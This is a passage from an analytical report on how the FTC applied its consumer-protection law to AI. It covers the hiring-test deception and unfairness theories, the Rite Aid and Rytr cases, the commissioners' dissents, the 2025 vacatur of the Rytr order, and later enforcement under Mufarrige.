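In a deception case, the FTC would start with the advertisement. "Bias-free" is an express claim, so the agency can presume that it matters to buyers. It would then ask what studies the vendor had when it published the claim. If the vendor had none, it would lose for lack of substantiation, even if later research showed that the test was fair. If the vendor's files contained the 60 and 40 figures, it would struggle to defend the claim. The FTC would not need to identify an applicant who had unfairly lost a job.

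The vendor's best defence would be to argue that employers understand "bias-free" to mean that the test ignores race and predicts job performance equally well for everyone, which can be true even when pass rates differ. Its customers may be large companies with lawyers and statisticians, who would read the claim more carefully than a parent choosing an app. "Improve diversity" is even vaguer, because the result depends on how the employer hired before. The vendor could also delete the advertisement and keep selling the test, which would end the deception without helping any applicant.

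An unfairness claim would challenge the test itself, so the FTC could bring one even if the vendor had not advertised the test. But the FTC would need to know what happened to the applicants, and employers would hold much of that information. It would also have to show that the test kept people from getting jobs, which is difficult if employers also used interviews and references. Applicants probably could not avoid the injury, since someone who needs the job has to take the test.

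The vendor could then argue that the benefits outweigh the harm. The test might be cheaper than interviews and less biased than the managers who used to conduct them. If managers had accepted 60 of every 100 white applicants and 30 of every 100 Black applicants, the test would have narrowed the gap. The FTC would have a stronger case if it showed that another test predicted performance just as well with a smaller gap.

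A court might also ask whether job applicants are "consumers", since they buy nothing from the vendor. Levine pointed to more than $80 million in relief that the FTC had secured for gig workers, which shows that the agency was willing to protect people looking for work. But those cases mostly involved companies that misled workers or withheld their money. A vendor that sells a test to an employer has a less direct relationship with the applicants.

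For a tool like this, a deception case is easier to win, but an unfairness case is more useful. Levine's statement to Axios that AI claims must be "truthful and substantiated" is well supported. His suggestion that the FTC Act can deal with discrimination is plausible, but it depends on evidence that the agency may struggle to get.

### Settlements and court rulings

In the AI cases Levine cited, no court ruled on his theory after hearing both sides argue it. WealthPress, NGL and Rite Aid had agreed to settle by the time the FTC filed its complaints, so no judge heard them contest the facts or the law. For Passport, Levine spoke of the relief the FTC had obtained but cited no ruling.

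Automators came closest. Three days after the FTC sued, a judge froze the defendants' assets and put a receiver in charge of their companies. Judges consider how likely the FTC is to win before granting such an order, so it is some evidence for the FTC's case, but this judge had heard only from the FTC. The rest of the case was resolved by agreement, and the defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations. The final order from the US District Court for the Southern District of California has a section headed "Findings of Fact", but on the alleged deception it records only that the FTC "alleges" violations.

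This matters little for false advertising, because the rules are old and courts have applied them to many products. Levine could also point to a case about ordinary software. In September 2023, an FTC administrative law judge found in an opinion of more than 200 pages that Intuit had deceived the public with its "free" TurboTax advertisements. The ruling came from inside the agency, but Intuit had contested the case. The result would probably be the same if a company lied about AI instead of the price.

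The lack of a ruling matters much more for Rite Aid, where the FTC was applying unfairness to a company's use of software. Rite Aid had little reason to fight, because it had filed for bankruptcy two months before the complaint and the FTC had also accused it of breaking a 2010 order on data security. The commissioners approved the case 3–0 while both Republican seats were empty, so the vote did not show whether the theory had support from both parties. A richer retailer with evidence that its cameras reduced theft could have made a court weigh the benefits against the injuries. The FTC might well have won, but Levine left office without such a ruling.

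## How lawyers, industry and other commissioners responded

At least five law firms wrote about Levine's September 2023 speech to the National Advertising Division, and none of them disputed that the FTC Act covers AI. The trade association and the Republican commissioners who later criticized the FTC accepted that too. They objected to how far the agency stretched the Act, especially in a 2024 case against Rytr, an AI writing tool.

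### Law firms and industry groups

The law firms mostly summarized the speech, and some predicted more cases. The most practical note was *“Don’t wait to get a CID from the FTC,” Levine Warns Advertisers*, from Frankfurt Kurnit's Advertising Law Updates. A CID is a civil investigative demand, similar to a subpoena. The firm repeated Levine's advice that companies clean up their advertising before receiving one, and his statement that the bureau's actions had risen by more than 70% between fiscal years 2021 and 2022.

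Frankfurt Kurnit also listed AI conduct that might be illegal, including releasing AI tools before assessing and reducing their risks. That item goes further than the rest of the list because Section 5 does not expressly require a risk assessment. The FTC would have to show that skipping one made a practice unfair, as it tried to do with Rite Aid three months later. Hunton, another law firm, quoted Levine as saying in person that the agency was then mainly seeing "claims around the use of AI".

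Venable's *FTC Consumer Protection Chief Sam Levine Outlines FTC Priorities* (2023) was neutral in tone. The firm observed that Levine kept asking for more resources and for the return of the FTC's lost refund power, and that he seemed to know he would get neither soon. It also pointed out that although the term "dark patterns" (website designs that manipulate people) may be new, the FTC still has to prove that the conduct breaks an existing law. The FTC has to prove the same in cases involving AI.

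The least friendly note was Proskauer's *FTC Continues to Stake Out Role as Key AI Regulator* (2023). The firm wrote of "perceived" harms and said the FTC planned to regulate AI "swiftly, aggressively, and proactively". It treated the speech as an announcement of FTC policy and did not name Levine, although he had said the views were his own. Proskauer expected the agency to seek power to define permitted uses of AI in advance. It objected to the FTC's ambitions, but even it did not argue that Section 5 excludes AI.

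That silence is only weak evidence that the lawyers agreed with Levine, because law firms have little reason to argue with a regulator in a client newsletter and may benefit from making enforcement sound imminent.

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), an industry group with nearly 400 member companies, wrote to Khan in November 2024 to oppose the Rytr settlement. But in its *Letter to FTC on Rytr Order* (2024), SIIA quoted with approval the 2023 joint pledge that existing law applies to automated systems, and urged the FTC to stick to that approach.

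Jung (2024), a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, went further in slides for a talk. He adopted Khan's phrase that there is no AI exemption and listed the sale or use of racially biased algorithms among the things the FTC Act prohibits. He added that the FTC was not the "Artificial Intelligence" Commission and that Congress would have to decide whether to create one. SIIA and Jung were responding to Khan and to the Commission's cases, and neither mentioned Levine.

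### The 2023 nomination hearing

The day after Levine's speech, the Senate Commerce Committee questioned three FTC nominees: Slaughter, a Democrat seeking a second term, and Republicans Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak. Mintz's *Continue to Watch Out for the FTC* covered the speech and the hearing together. Senator John Thune asked whether the FTC had authority to regulate AI or should leave it to Congress.

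Slaughter answered that existing law applies to new technologies but that the FTC might also need new authority. Ferguson agreed with her that the FTC enforces its laws across all industries, and said that "a grand regulatory framework for AI" was a matter for Congress. Holyoak wanted the agency to "apply the laws that we have" against AI-driven scams and to work with Congress on any gaps.

Levine could have given any of these answers. The law firm Mintz called the nominees unanimous but warned that they might still disagree about how to use the FTC's authority. It gave the example of algorithmic disgorgement, which forces a company to delete algorithms it developed with illegally collected data. A commissioner can also believe that Section 5 covers AI and still think that a particular AI company has done nothing wrong.

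### Operation AI Comply

On 25 September 2024 the FTC announced the Operation AI Comply cases, and Khan repeated her statement that the law has no exemption for AI, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Enforcement Sweep Targets ‘Fever Pitch’ of AI Scams*. The five companies were DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Ecommerce Empire Builders, FBA Machine and Rytr, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Businesses Using Unproven, Deceptive, and Fraudulent AI Systems* (2024) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group.

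DoNotPay sold an "AI lawyer" and promised to replace the "$200-billion-dollar legal industry". The FTC alleged that the company had not tested whether its chatbot could do a lawyer's work. Ascend, Empire Builders and FBA Machine promised customers that AI would help them earn passive income from online shops, much as Automators had.

The commissioners approved these four cases 5–0, as SIIA pointed out, and the association called them traditional deception cases well within the FTC's authority. Kelley Drye's *Amidst AI Crackdown Hype, FTC Stakes Out Aggressive New Position on Unfairness* described them as "fairly straightforward". Ferguson wrote separately to support the action against DoNotPay. The whole Commission and at least one major trade association therefore supported Levine's position on false claims about AI.

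### The case against Rytr

Rytr sold a writing assistant with 43 "use cases", including emails, blog posts and song lyrics. Subscribers paid $9 a month for up to 100,000 characters, or $29 for unlimited text. In the "Testimonial & Review" use case, the user entered a product title or some keywords, chose a tone and a language, and received up to three draft reviews.

The FTC alleged that the drafts contained specific, often important details unrelated to what the user had typed. Rytr's records showed that 24 subscribers had each generated more than 10,000 reviews and 114 had each generated more than 1,000. One subscriber had produced reviews of garage-door repair companies all over the country.

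The complaint made two charges:

- Rytr had supplied the means and instrumentalities of deception. This theory goes back to a 1922 Supreme Court case about a manufacturer that sold falsely labelled "wool" clothing to shops. The shops knew that the labels were false, but their customers did not, and the Court held the manufacturer responsible for giving the shops the means to commit fraud.
- Rytr's service was also unfair in itself. The FTC alleged that it was likely only to help people post fake reviews and had "no or de minimis" legitimate use, which would leave almost no benefit to weigh against the harm.

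Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service dedicated to generating reviews or marketed for that purpose. The commission approved the settlement 3–2, with both Republicans voting against it.

The law firm Kelley Drye noted that the FTC usually combines a means-and-instrumentalities charge with an allegation that somebody deceived consumers, but this complaint did not allege that anyone had posted a fake review. Some of the FTC's evidence was text that its own investigators had generated. The firm thought any company that provides services to others should take note of the complaint, whether or not it used AI.

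In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, Ferguson (2024) argued that the doctrine had traditionally covered two kinds of supplier. Some sell a product that is deceptive in itself or useful only for breaking the law, such as mislabelled art or punch boards for illegal lotteries. Others supply misleading marketing material that someone else passes on to consumers. In his view, Rytr did neither, because an honest customer could use its tool to draft an honest review.

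Ferguson accepted that a company can be liable for selling a tool with honest uses, but only if it knows, or has reason to know, that the buyer will use the tool to deceive. His example was a clockmaker that licensed its famous trademark and did nothing when it learned that the licensee was using it to fool buyers. The FTC had recently proposed the same knowledge requirement for suppliers in its impersonation rule. Without that requirement, Ferguson wrote, the makers of pencils, printers and word processors would be breaking the law too. He also thought that punishing a company for a product that helps people write threatened free speech.

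Holyoak (2024), in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, addressed unfairness. She thought the injury was speculative because the FTC had no evidence that any draft had reached a consumer. She also listed benefits that the majority had ignored. A drafting aid saves time, and even an invented detail can be useful. For example, a draft review of dog shampoo that mentions shedding might remind the owner that the dog has been shedding more than usual.

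Holyoak's broader complaint was that the FTC used settlements to advance legal claims that a court would probably reject, and that other companies then changed their behaviour for fear of being next. In a footnote she quoted her earlier criticism that the FTC had treated discrimination as an unfair practice only in consent orders, "outside the scrutiny of courts". That fairly describes the cases Levine relied on for his claim about algorithmic bias.

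In December 2024, the FTC majority replied by letter to commenters on the settlement. It told SIIA, the trade group TechNet and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the case was narrow, that it depended on the huge numbers of reviews, and that offering a review generator was not automatically illegal. Consumer Reports (2024) supported the settlement and called the injury to consumers foreseeable. Three other consumer groups asked the FTC to go further and make Rytr restrict its output when a prompt was clearly meant to produce reviews in bulk, but the agency thought the ban was enough. Imposing that limit instead of the ban would have met much of Holyoak's objection, because honest customers could have kept the tool.

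The majority's best evidence was the number of reviews some customers generated. Nobody buys enough products to write 10,000 honest reviews, so a company with such customers arguably has reason to know what they are doing. But the FTC did not allege that Rytr knew, or had reason to know, that its customers were deceiving anyone, and a draft review is unlikely to mislead shoppers if nobody posts it.

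The dissenters were therefore right about the complaint as the FTC wrote it. Their comparison with pencils is much less convincing, because a pencil does not make up the content of a review. A complaint that cited a few published fake reviews and evidence that Rytr knew about them would probably have passed Ferguson's test.

Ferguson also used the no-exemption argument against the majority. He wrote that the law should punish people who lie and cheat with generative AI "no differently than if they use quill and parchment", but that the FTC should not "bend the law to get at AI". Levine had said in 2023 that companies could be liable for helping others commit fraud with AI. Ferguson agreed that they could be if they knew about the fraud, so the legal disagreement was narrower than his references to pencils and typewriters suggested.

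### What the FTC kept and rejected after January 2025

By February 2025 Ferguson was chairman and had chosen Mufarrige, formerly Holyoak's chief of staff, to replace Levine. That July the White House, in its AI Action Plan, told the FTC to review past orders and seek to change any that "unduly burden AI innovation". In December the agency set aside the Rytr order, its first action under the plan, according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*. Ferguson and Mark Meador, both Republicans, were the only commissioners left, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FTC Vacates Consent Order Against AI Company Rytr* (2025).

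The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* largely adopted the dissents. It found that the complaint described no recognized form of means-and-instrumentalities liability and no likely injury. It also pointed out that the earlier majority had contradicted itself by alleging that the tool had almost no legitimate use, when its own complaint described a service that gave people an editable first draft of a review.

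The order left in place the doctrine that a supplier can be liable if it knows, or has reason to know, that a customer will use its product to break Section 5. The commissioners also promised to keep acting against people who use AI to break the law or who deceive consumers about what their AI can do, and cited DoNotPay as an example.

Some lawyers took the reversal to mean more than that. Hogan Lovells wrote in *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* that the agency would require evidence of consumer harm before using unfairness. DiResta (2026), in *Where the FTC Stands on AI*, described a shift towards "actual evidence of consumer harm rather than speculative risk". They may be right about which cases the FTC will bring, but the statute still covers a practice that is "likely to cause" substantial injury, so the FTC can act before anyone is harmed. The commissioners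 faulted the Rytr complaint for failing to show even that injury was likely.

No court has ruled on either view of Rytr. The company agreed to the settlement in 2024 and to its removal in 2025, so a future Commission could just as easily revive the theory that this one dropped.

The FTC also kept the rule against fake reviews that it had finalized under Levine, and wrote to companies to remind them of it. Fox Rothschild's *FTC Dismissal of Settlement With AI Company Signals Shift in Enforcement Focus* (2026) describes a shift in enforcement focus from the technology that could produce fake reviews to the people who publish them. This shift makes legal sense, but it leaves the agency pursuing many small businesses when it might have dealt with one supplier.

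Cases about false claims continued. The FTC obtained permanent bans against Ascend and Empire Builders in mid-2025, according to an update to Werner (2024), in *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes*. In Mufarrige (2026), in *Prepared Remarks for Venable Advertising Law Symposium*, the new director highlighted three more cases:

- Workado advertised a tool that could detect AI-written text with 98.3% accuracy. The FTC alleged that in tests on non-academic writing it was right only 53.2% of the time.
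- Air AI claimed that its "conversational AI" could replace human customer service staff. The FTC sued in August 2025, alleging that customers did not earn the promised profits or even recover what they had paid.
- Cleo AI agreed to pay $17 million over misleading promises about cash advances.

Workado is the best test of Levine's argument among these cases, because the claim was about how well an AI system worked and anyone could check it. Cleo AI is the weakest test because, although the company used AI to decide how much cash to advance, as Laura Kim of the law firm Covington explained, the FTC alleged that customers got less money, or got it later, than the company had led them to expect.

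Mufarrige even defended such cases with an argument close to Levine's view that honest innovators suffer when cheats go unpunished. He said tackling deception was "critical to fostering broad adoption" of a new product.

The sharper break was over rules and new legal theories. Mufarrige told the National Advertising Division in September 2025 that the FTC had closed all the AI-related rulemakings begun under Biden, including one on commercial surveillance. He also accused the previous Commission of "backdoor-legislating" through settlements, blog posts and policy statements. Coyer (2026) reported in *FTC to Avoid AI Regs, Focus on Kids’ Privacy, Sparing Rulemaking* that Mufarrige said in January 2026 there was "no appetite for anything AI-related" among the agency's planned rules.

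Mufarrige still applied the unfairness test in his September speech, to practices that cause children significant harm. The same month, the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain how they monitor the effects of their companion chatbots on children and teenagers. The FTC issued the orders under its power to demand information and did not accuse any of the companies of breaking the law. But the AI cases he described in the two speeches were about misleading customers, and none resembled the Rite Aid case.

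### Levine in New York

Levine now heads New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection under Mayor Zohran Mamdani. Weingarten (2026) reported in January, in *Former FTC bureau head Levine starts anew in NYC*, that Levine had promised to use the post to provide "economic relief" for residents.

His early work there included action against tow-truck operators accused of towing cars illegally, audits of companies' compliance with labour law, and a crackdown on deceptive offers of free tax preparation, according to *How Biden’s former consumer protection chief is picking up the torch* (2026). None of this work involved AI, but the tax-preparation crackdown closely resembles the FTC's case against Intuit.
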